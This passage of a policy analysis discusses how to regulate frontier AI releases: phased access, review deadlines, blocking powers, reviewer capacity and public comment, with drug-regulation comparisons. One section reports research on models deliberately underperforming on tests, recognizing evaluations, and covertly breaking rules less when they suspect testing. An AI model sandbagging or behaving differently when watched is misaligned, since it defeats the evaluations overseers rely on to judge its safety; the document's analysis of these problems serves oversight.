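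Acemoglu and Lensman's model favors waiting because knowledge arrives with time, while the model of Guerreiro and colleagues favors a small early release because knowledge comes from use. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe work by the economist Joshua Gans in which learning from use can justify faster adoption as long as society can reverse it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly calls for more small-scale experiments rather than a pause.

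Before an AI model is released, skilled attackers can discover a dangerous capability, and researchers can learn from incidents involving similar models elsewhere. But a developer cannot observe how the model affects students or office workers until some of them use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help society learn, and leave experiments in a few sectors to later research.

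### The costs of a long test

While a model is being tested, the public goes without its benefits, some of which may concern safety. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems, but those flaws remain during the testing period.

People can keep using older models during a testing period, so a delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements. If the best available model already does nine-tenths of what the new one does, the public loses about a tenth of a year's benefit from a year's delay. But a two-year rule would apply to every new model, so the public would always be at least two years behind the developers, which is a large gap when models improve quickly.

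A long test is also hard to finance. A drug company can spend a decade on trials because a patent may protect the drug from copies for years after approval. An AI developer can't count on years of sales, because a competitor may release a better model within months. Large companies could survive a two-year wait by selling their older models, but a startup with one model and no revenue might not. Requiring years of testing could therefore leave the market to the largest companies.

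Tests can go out of date as well. If GPT-4's testers had taken 32 months instead of about six, they would have finished in spring 2025, around the time OpenAI released its o3 model. Testers still using a list of questions from 2022 would have learned little about the risks in 2025.

This argument is stronger against fixed tests than against long ones. A longer period gives testers time to adopt new methods and find flaws that nobody knew how to look for at the beginning. A rule could require the regulator to update its tests every six months. It could also let the regulator end a test early if people have widely used a similar model without serious harm.

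The hardest problem is that rivals may not wait, which weakens the case for testing both hosted and open-weight models. For dangers that come from misuse, a test is useful roughly until others outside the rule offer the same capability, which took about six months for GPT-2. Nobody knows in advance how long that will take, so the rule would need a way to shorten a test that rivals had made pointless.

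Foreign rivals matter less when the risk comes from a flaw in the model itself. If a model gives patients bad medical advice or tends to delete its users' files, keeping it off the market protects people whatever foreign companies do, unless those people switch to a foreign model with the same flaw. A government can also require foreign companies to pass the same test before they sell to its residents, as it does with drugs. This would protect domestic customers and remove much of the foreign companies' advantage in the home market, though not abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues limit their analysis to a single country and think international cooperation is essential when AI systems cause harm across borders.

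### Widening access in phases

Phased permission is the most promising compromise between a short test and a long ban. It works like a staged release, except that the regulator, rather than the developer, decides when to widen access. A two-year version might look like this:

| Phase | Who can use the model | Minimum length | What it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government and independent testers | 2 months | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |
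| 2 | About 1,000 vetted professionals | 4 months | Failures in real work |
| 3 | Up to 100,000 customers with verified identities | 6 months | Rarer failures and some misuse |
| 4 | The public, on the developer's servers, without the riskiest functions | 12 months | Slow harms and large-scale misuse |

The public would get most of the model after one year instead of two. As in drug trials, larger groups reveal rarer failures. A failure that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the second phase but is almost certain to appear in the third.

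In the simple model, early access could have a much lower expected cost than a closed test. With a large loss and slow testing, the best closed test lasted 32 months and had an expected cost of 52. Suppose early access preserves 40 percent of the benefit, so each month of delay adds 0.6 to the cost instead of 1, and real use doubles the rate at which testers find flaws. The best length falls only to 28 months, but the expected cost falls to 23. Early users might suffer some of the harm themselves, but even if that amounted to a tenth of the expected loss from an untested release, the total would be 33.

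The regulator could also widen access by adding permitted uses rather than users. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by barring a technology from its most harmful uses until a set date and leaving other uses free. Under such a rule, a model might be allowed to translate documents in its first year but not to control equipment at a power station until its third. The developer can enforce some of these limits on a hosted model by withholding tools or checking who its customers are. Limits based on a user's purpose are harder to enforce, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

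Early users may also differ from later ones. A thousand vetted engineers won't behave like teenagers or criminals, so a second phase with few problems is weak evidence that the third will be safe. Paid attackers should therefore keep testing the model throughout. To study harms that develop slowly, the regulator could choose some early users by lottery. If 400 schools applied for access and 200 received it at random, researchers could compare student results between the two groups after a year. A lottery would also partly address the complaint that developers or officials give early access to the companies they favor.

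Each expansion of access makes a rollback harder, because more businesses depend on the model and will object to losing it. The rule should therefore state, before the first phase begins, which findings would prevent the next phase from starting, such as a jailbreak that still works after a month of attempts to fix it. A phase should also be extended if the model has had too few users to provide useful evidence.

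An open-weight model could go through the same phases in hosted form, and the developer would publish the weights only after the fourth.

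## Running the review and deciding what happens at its deadline

A testing period of any length needs a procedure. If the law sets only a number of days, the developer and the reviewers can argue about when the count began, which version of the model it covered and whether a missing document stopped it. The law also has to say what happens if the reviewers haven't reached a decision by the deadline.

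### From submission to decision

A 60-day review of one model could follow these steps. The lengths are only suggestions.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | The clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Developer | Hands over the model's documents, its own test results, a description of the safeguards and the release plan | Not started |
| Completeness check | Agency | Confirms within 5 working days that the model runs and that nothing on a published list is missing | Not started |
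| Start | Agency | Sends the developer a dated notice | Day 0 |
| Access | Developer | Provides one version with safeguards and one without | Stops if access fails |
| Tests | Agency | Runs its standard tests, then has skilled attackers work on the model | Days 1 to 35 |
| Reply | Developer | Answers the draft findings | Days 36 to 45 |
| Retest | Agency | Checks any fixes | Days 46 to 55, after a stop while the developer makes them |
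| Decision | A named official | Allows, limits or refuses the release, with written reasons | By day 60 |

The completeness check exists because a deadline is fair only if the reviewers have what they need on the first day. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review. An AI agency should be able to do this in a week, since it only has to run some sample tests and compare the documents with a list. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that it can later confirm that the developer released the tested version.

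Reviewers need the version without safeguards to learn what the model can do in the hands of someone who steals it or gets past its protections. The version with safeguards shows what a customer could get from it and how much effort that would take. Tests without safeguards would miss any improvement in the protections. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found jailbreaks for every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the first one's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second.

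Proposals differ on how much the developer must hand over. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Energy Department request a model's code, training data and weights. Anthropic's proposal would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models, unredacted safety reports and reasonable answers to questions. Having the weights lets testers retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The agency could avoid much of that risk by retraining the model on the developer's own servers.

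The developer's reply can catch mistakes in the testing. Suppose testers report that a model broke into a practice network, and the developer shows that someone had left the password in a file by accident. The testers can rerun the task before the official decides. If the problem is real, the developer fixes it and the agency tests the model again. The retest should include some tests that the model passed the first time, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it handles others.

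The official who decides should not be on the testing team, so that the testers can report their findings without having to defend the consequences. If the official refuses, they should state what the developer would have to change.

### When the clock should stop

The deadline limits the reviewers' time, so the clock should stop while they are waiting for the developer. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting the time the company takes to answer its questions. For an AI model, the clock should stop when the reviewers lose access to the model, when the developer withholds something on the published list, and while the developer repairs a flaw. It should not stop because the reviewing agency is short of staff.

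An agency that wants to delay a product without refusing it can keep asking for more information. In the best-known case, this turned out well. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, and under the 1938 drug law it could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application inadequate, and each time the 60 days began again. The company complained to her superiors. By the time it withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had sound scientific reasons for her questions, but an official without them could use the same power to hold up a harmless AI model and never have to defend a refusal.

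Developers can also exploit the deadline. If models are released automatically at a deadline that can't be paused, a developer gains by answering reviewers' questions slowly. It can also send thousands of pages of results in the last week, or replace the model with a better one halfway through the review. To handle late material, the FDA can extend its deadline by up to three months when a company makes a major addition to its application.

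Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. The government can make only one formal request for more information, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after they have largely complied. An AI law could similarly allow the agency one combined request for information, signed by a senior official. After that, the agency could pause the review again only if it lost access to the model or the model changed. If the agency published its reason for each pause, developers and legislators could see whether it treated companies alike.

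### Why passing the tests is limited evidence

Suppose one in ten models submitted for review has a dangerous capability, the tests detect it 70 percent of the time, and safe models always pass. About 3 percent of the models that pass will still be dangerous. If the tests detect the capability only 35 percent of the time, nearly 7 percent will be. Passing therefore makes it less likely that a model is dangerous, but how much less depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for real frontier models.

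Testers may miss an ability that a model has. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little extra training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder case of a model that hides its abilities. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Changing the prompts didn't reliably restore the hidden ability, but training on a single correct example did. That training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding something.

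The researchers had trained those models to underperform, so the experiment shows whether testers would notice, not how often ordinary models underperform. It still supports giving reviewers the right to retrain a model. Whether a weak first score came from concealment or poor testing also matters little for a release decision, because an attacker could retrain a stolen or downloaded model in the same way.

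Models can also recognize tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but another experiment from 2025 suggests that some do.

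In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for example by withholding information from users. The rate of such behavior in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was in a test, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced the bad behavior. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

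This problem has already prevented an outside tester from reaching a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, got an early version on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release. It saw no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model often said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment.

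A release rule should let reviewers report that a test was inconclusive, and should not count that as a pass. It could then require a second method, such as replaying real customer requests with personal details removed, or a narrower release while the tests continue. Reviewers can also leave a safety margin by acting when a model comes close to a dangerous level. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps quarterly at first and eventually writing some without the developers' involvement. Secret tests make it harder to prepare a model for particular questions, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested.

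### The power to block and the default on expiry

The default on expiry is the outcome that applies if the reviewer misses the deadline. Releasing the model automatically protects developers from a slow agency. Automatic refusal keeps models that haven't been fully reviewed from reaching the public, but it also makes delay the safest choice for officials, who would be blamed for a disaster but would face little criticism for holding up a useful model. An extension is a compromise, as long as it can't be repeated indefinitely.

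OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, 2026, would make evaluation compulsory but automatically allow release at the deadline, even if CAISI hasn't finished because it lacks staff. The requirement would begin once CAISI had the capacity to test the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The blueprint calls for the deadline to be set in law but doesn't specify its length.

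The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this rule is weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. OpenAI's plan does give developers one incentive to finish the review. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation, so a developer that released its model by default could lose government customers. That would matter to a company selling to the Pentagon, but much less to one selling mainly to consumers.

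Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published eight days later, would give the government more power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says it proposes a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. The framework is more tentative. It recommends that governments ultimately be able to block or deter dangerous releases, sets out several ways to do so, and accepts that they could start with something lighter.

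In the main option, an agency could act on four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on the developer's next models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One suggested safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any of these.

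Anthropic's framework has no waiting period before release, so there is no deadline to miss. The rule on evaluators' time could still discourage rushed testing, since the developer would risk a penalty afterward. Another optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If government testers with classified knowledge found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency would have no grounds to act. A legislature that adopted this safeguard should add the government's own test results to the list of grounds for action.

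Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. His proposal doesn't cover what happens if the body needs more than 30 days. In the voluntary stage, the developer could presumably release the model anyway, but once passing was required, it seems the model would have to stay off the market until the body finished.

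The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in testing but not to get a good result. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer joined an Energy Department testing program and supplied what the department asked for. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark and no deadline for the tests, so a company that had handed over everything could apparently release its model while the tests were still running, or after a bad report. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the law's enactment, and the program would end after seven years.

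The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to hire private organizations licensed by CAISI to continuously assess whether their precautions against catastrophe were good enough (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Under that bill, a private reviewer that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even during development.

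Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should go out. The Secretary can stop a model in an emergency, but without an emergency finding the release goes ahead. Sexton wants a compulsory review by CAISI or licensed private reviewers, and a model that fails could not be released. He says decisions to block or allow a model should have a time limit and be reversible where possible, but he doesn't say how long the review should last or what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision.

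| Proposal | Power to block a release | Default on expiry | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | None | Release | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, possibly through a court | No review clock | Company proposal; a related draft bill is circulating in Congress |
| Hassabis's standards body | None at first; later a model must pass | Not stated | Proposal; no such body is known to be operating |
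| Sexton's memo | Yes | Not stated | Think-tank proposal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No review clock | No known action since referral to committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | No routine decision before release | No review clock | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act, now under revision |

Several of these proposals have advanced a little since they appeared. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog running by the end of the year. Within days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,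 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, a majority in both chambers but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Reuters took Trump's remarks in September to mean that he wouldn't sign new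 rules for AI.

None of these proposals combines approval power with a clear rule for a late review. A workable rule would let the agency extend the review once, by, say, 30 days, if it published its reasons. If the agency still hadn't decided, a hosted model could go to a limited group of vetted users while the review continued. An open-weight model should stay unreleased until the agency decides, because the agency could not reverse a mistaken release. The developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date, so that the agency cannot block a release by not deciding.

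### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines may also lower the quality of reviewers' decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most applications within 6 months for drugs that promised a major advance and within 12 months, later 10, for others. Missing a deadline did not result in automatic approval, but Congress had to renew the program every five years, so the agency had a strong reason to keep to its schedule.

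*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing a form of the drug.

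Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, which means the true effect could be small or very large. The study is also observational. Difficult applications may take longer to review, and a drug with an unclear safety record could be approved near the deadline for that reason alone. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably difficult too.

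FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and disputed the link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their main finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a larger analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. Drug approvals in several countries rose in December and at the end of each month, and the drugs approved then had more reports of serious side effects.

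These studies make it likely that time pressure leads to some worse decisions, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Deadlines can still be worthwhile, because patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. For AI, the danger of a rushed decision is greatest if the reviewers can approve a model and Congress judges them by how often they finish on time. An agency that can only advise can't rush an approval, but it may write a less thorough report to meet the deadline.

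Some precautions would take little effort. Reviewers should be able to get an extension without it counting against them, and the agency should publish how many decisions it makes in the final week. It could also retest models approved in that week a month after their release. The developer should reply well before the deadline, as in the 60-day schedule, because an official who receives new evidence on day 58 has little choice but to trust it or refuse approval.

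### How many reviews CAISI could handle

CAISI had a budget of about $15 million in 2026. Sexton considers this too little to assess models systematically, and says people across the political spectrum widely agree that the center is understaffed. The budget limits how many reviews CAISI could finish by a deadline. If it spent two-thirds of its budget on staff who cost $300,000 each, it could employ roughly 33 people. If a 60-day review needed ten of them full time, CAISI could run three reviews at once, or about 18 a year, with almost no staff left for other work.

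Eighteen might be enough for a year's major releases, but companies often release models within weeks of their rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five submitted a model in the same month, two models would have no reviewers. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developers release both unexamined, while a rule that required approval would make the two companies fall behind the other three through no fault of their own.

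The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year, which on the same assumptions would pay for 222 people and 22 reviews at once. But authorizing money only permits Congress to spend it, and a later budget could provide less. A law could guard against a shortfall by making reviews compulsory only after CAISI has shown it can complete a set number of them on time.

Funding alone won't be enough to run the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the shortage of experts limits testing more than computing power does, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Many of these experts work for the companies under review, at salaries the government can't match. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary government posts for industry researchers. The institute notes that faster hiring doesn't close the pay gap and that temporary posts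 create a revolving door between government and industry. CAISI's staff would also need security clearances and classified computers before they could use what intelligence agencies know about weapons and cyberattacks.

Private reviewers could add capacity, but they would hire from the same small pool of experts. The institute thinks government testers might be quicker to set up than a licensed private industry, and easier to keep independent, because there are only about five developers. This argument would be weaker if a rule also covered internal models and frequent updates, which it probably should.

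Developers could pay for the reviews through fees, as drug companies do. A fee of $3 million per review would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model, and thirty reviews a year would raise $90 million, six times CAISI's current budget. Developers should pay the fee whatever the result, so that the agency's funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.

### Large firms, captured reviewers and political pressure

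A compulsory review could protect the biggest developers from competition. The Institute for Security and Technology compares such a review to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. For a startup with no older models to sell, the delay would hurt more than the fee.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, replies that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, and that public standards would reduce the power of companies that now set their own rules. The first point is a fair answer for most startups, which will never train a model above the threshold, but it doesn't help the rare company that does. A law could waive that company's fee and put its review first in the queue, which would remove much of the disadvantage if the review took 60 days, but not if it took two years.

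Companies could also shape the review to suit themselves. Hawley objects to letting AI companies write the rules for their own industry, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Helping to design the measurements could be a less obvious way to influence the review. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure how far AI has begun to improve itself, using data the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines such a measure also decides what counts as dangerous. Sexton sees a similar risk in the FRONTIER Act, because a private reviewer may approve whatever its client submits if the client can replace it.

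The government can't exclude the companies, because they know their models best, but it can separate their advice from the decision. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them for rigor and assigning the best ones to developers at random in important cases. The agency should write the final tests itself and publish its general methods. Reviewers who leave should have to wait before working for a company they reviewed. Random assignment seems especially useful, because it removes evaluators' reward for being lenient even if the industry still pays them.

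Officials might also use a review to punish or reward companies. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June shows how this could happen. Sexton recounts that another company found a jailbreak and told administration officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued its export order, and later lifted it without explaining what had changed. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet it faced no such order, and he asks whether Anthropic's poor relations with the Pentagon played a part. There is no public proof that they did, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government did not publish its reasons.

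Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a law could at least make its use predictable. This is persuasive if the law also limits the existing power. If officials could still use export controls whenever they disliked the result of a review, developers would face two vetoes instead of one. The law should therefore make the review the normal way to stop a release on safety grounds, hold models of similar capability to the same standard, and require written reasons.

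Requiring the government to go to court before it blocks a model would be a stronger protection. Senate negotiators were discussing a role for the federal courts in September, according to Reuters, and Anthropic's framework includes one. A judge could ask why the government had stopped one company's model and not another's. But few judges can assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a case could take longer than the review. Anthropic suggests letting an emergency order take effect at once and expire after a set period unless a court upholds it.

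## Running a public comment period

A government could ask for comments on the general rules for releasing models, or on the release of one model. Comment on the rules would cover questions such as how long tests last and which capabilities count as dangerous, and might happen once every few years. Comment on a single release would cover whether that model, with its safeguards, is ready for the public, and would happen for every covered model. American law already requires comment on general rules in most cases. Comment on single releases would need a new statute, or a regulation in which the agency committed to seeking it.

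### How comment on general rules works

Federal agencies make most of their regulations through notice and comment, a procedure that Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It has six main steps:

1. The agency drafts a rule. If the rule is significant, for example because it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million, the agency also prepares a cost-benefit analysis, and a White House office normally reviews the draft.
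2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its legal authority and a link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.
3. Anyone may send written comments. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) gives the usual period as 30 to 90 days, but the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, sets no minimum.
4. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and publishes the final rule with its reasons.
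5. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later if it is a major rule. Congress can pass a resolution rejecting it.
6. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court.

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't mention answering them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces that duty to the courts, which reasoned that an agency that ignores a serious objection has not made a reasoned decision. In 2015 the Supreme Court described the duty as part of the required procedure. It covers significant comments, which are generally those that are relevant and would require a change to the rule if accepted. Agencies don't have to answer points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. An agency regulating AI could ignore a comment that just says AI is dangerous, but it would have to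 answer one showing that its cyberattack tests omit a type of controller that most water utilities use.

Judges can disagree about which comments an agency must answer and how fully. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment on a tax rule. One found the government's answer too cursory, and the other thought the comment too vague to need an answer. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not properly answered an objection about what would happen if the plan covered fewer states. Four dissenting justices thought only one comment in a huge file had raised the point, and ambiguously at best. Decisions like this give agencies a reason to write long, defensive answers, which slows them down.

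Courts also expect an agency to disclose the scientific data behind a proposed rule. This would be a problem for a release rule that relied on the classified federal benchmark, because the public would be commenting on a danger level without seeing how officials chose it. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing an unclassified justification for the level.

Agencies can skip prior comment if they have good cause, such as an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, about 11 percent, as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. They nearly always asked for comments on the interim rules afterward, but for more than half of those rules they issued no later final version in which they could reply. Levin notes that some courts distrust comment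 periods held after a rule takes effect, because officials are then less open to change.

The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions. The National Security Agency, which runs the benchmark for the current voluntary review, might claim this exemption for binding rules. A release law should prevent this. It could still allow emergency rules without prior comment if they expire after, say, 180 days.

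OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation proposes institutions that keep updating their standards, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint omits notice and comment. The institute argues that open consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the process, and that a predictable procedure lets them plan. However, an agency that updates its tests every few months can't take comments on each new question. It could take comments on the danger levels and general methods, and change individual test questions without consultation.

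### Why the release of one model needs its own provision

The Act separates rulemaking, which sets general policy for the future, from adjudication, which decides the rights of particular parties. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, counts licensing as adjudication. A decision to let one company release one model would almost certainly be adjudication too, and the Act does not require public comment for that.

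Agencies make most decisions on applications informally, with few procedural requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* lists the protections that usually apply, including a right to have a lawyer, notice of the reasons for a denial, and a presumption that courts can review the result. These protections mostly help the company that applied. A nurse worried about a model's medical advice would have no right to submit her views before the decision.

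Congress could instead require a formal hearing, with evidence and a presiding official. But the Act's rules for formal hearings don't apply to decisions that rest solely on tests. This exemption would probably cover a decision based only on a model's test score, but probably not one in which an official also weighed the safeguards and the release plan. A formal hearing could also take much longer than a 60-day review. A simpler law would require the agency to publish a file on each covered model, take written comments for a fixed time, and answer the significant ones before deciding.

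### Comment on a single crop, chemical, project or drug

Other fields have tried this. The table gives the time that the law or the agency allows.

| Decision | Time for the public | Must the agency reply to comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial of a genetically modified organism in the EU | A "reasonable" period that each country sets | The directive doesn't require it |
| Sale of such an organism in the EU | 30 days | The directive doesn't require it |
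| New chemical in the United States | 30 days, by EPA practice | No |
| US environmental impact statement | At least 45 days on the draft under federal rules until 2025; now varies by agency | Yes under the old rules; now varies |
| US drug before an FDA advisory committee | At least 15 days' notice, then normally an hour for speakers | No |

In the European Union, Article 9 of Directive 2001/18/EC requires national authorities to consult the public about field trials of genetically modified organisms. The authority normally has 90 days to decide, and the consultation can extend this by at most 30 days. When a company applies to sell such an organism, Article 24 requires the European Commission to publish a summary of the application, and the assessment report if it is favorable. The public then has 30 days to comment, and the Commission passes the comments to national authorities.

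Genetically modified food usually goes through a separate regulation, which allows 30 days for public comment after the EU's food safety authority publishes its opinion. Earlier, the authority asks the public whether it has missed any relevant studies. An AI agency could ask the same question, since people can answer it without access to the model. There is little sign that comments have decided the outcome for these crops. National governments have repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject them, which leaves the decision to the Commission, and it has generally followed the scientific opinion.

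An American company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, and since 2016 it has had to wait for the agency's decision on the risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to publish a notice of the chemical and its uses, and the agency invites comments for 30 days. But companies often claim that the chemical's exact identity is a trade secret, so the notice may give only a generic name. Even an expert can say little about a polymer without knowing what it is or who makes it. People commenting on an AI model would have the same problem if the developer could redact the test results.

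The comment period belongs in the statute because officials can withdraw a requirement that exists only in rules, as they did with environmental impact statements. For decades, federal rules required agencies to give the public at least 45 days to comment on the draft statement for a project such as a highway, and to respond in the final version. The White House's environmental council withdrew those rules in 2025, and several agencies have since made comment on drafts optional. The environmental statute itself requires agencies to request public comment only in the notice that starts the study. Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. The 45 days were a tiny part of that, although answering comments and preparing for lawsuits presumably added much more time.

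The FDA consults committees of outside experts on some drugs, but their votes do not bind it. Each committee meeting includes an open hearing where patients, doctors and advocacy groups can speak, some of them with funding from the manufacturer. In April 2016, more than 50 people spoke at a meeting on eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, and most wanted the FDA to approve it. The committee narrowly found the evidence insufficient, but the FDA approved the drug that September. Senior officials also had scientific arguments for approval, so the testimony may not have been decisive. Still, the case shows that the public won't always ask for caution, and many people who comment on an AI model may want it released sooner.

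For a drug with a wholly new active ingredient, the FDA must consult an advisory committee or explain why it didn't. A similar rule for AI could require a public hearing for the first model to reach a new danger level and written comments for all other models.

The better evidence that comments change outcomes comes from a 2006 study of 40 federal rules by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They found that businesses sent most of the comments, and that agencies moved their final rules further toward what businesses wanted as their share of the comments grew. Comments can therefore matter, but mainly when they come from groups with the money to write good ones.

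### What the public has been asked about AI

The United States held its main consultation on open-weight models in 2024. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and allowed 30 days for comments, until March 27. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contained about 40 questions, including whether weights count as widely available once 10,000 organizations have them or only once a million do, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread.

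NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362 and lists responses from nonprofits, companies and university researchers. On July 30, four months after the deadline, the agency published the report discussed earlier, which advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them for now. The agency also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models catching up.

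It is hard to tell what the comments changed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had commented in favor of openness, said the process had informed the report. But the agency had asked about the gap between closed and open models in its original notice, so that idea didn't depend on the responses. The agency also published no draft conclusions to compare with the final ones. An agency that wants people to see whether their comments matter should publish a proposed decision first. The report was official policy only briefly, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

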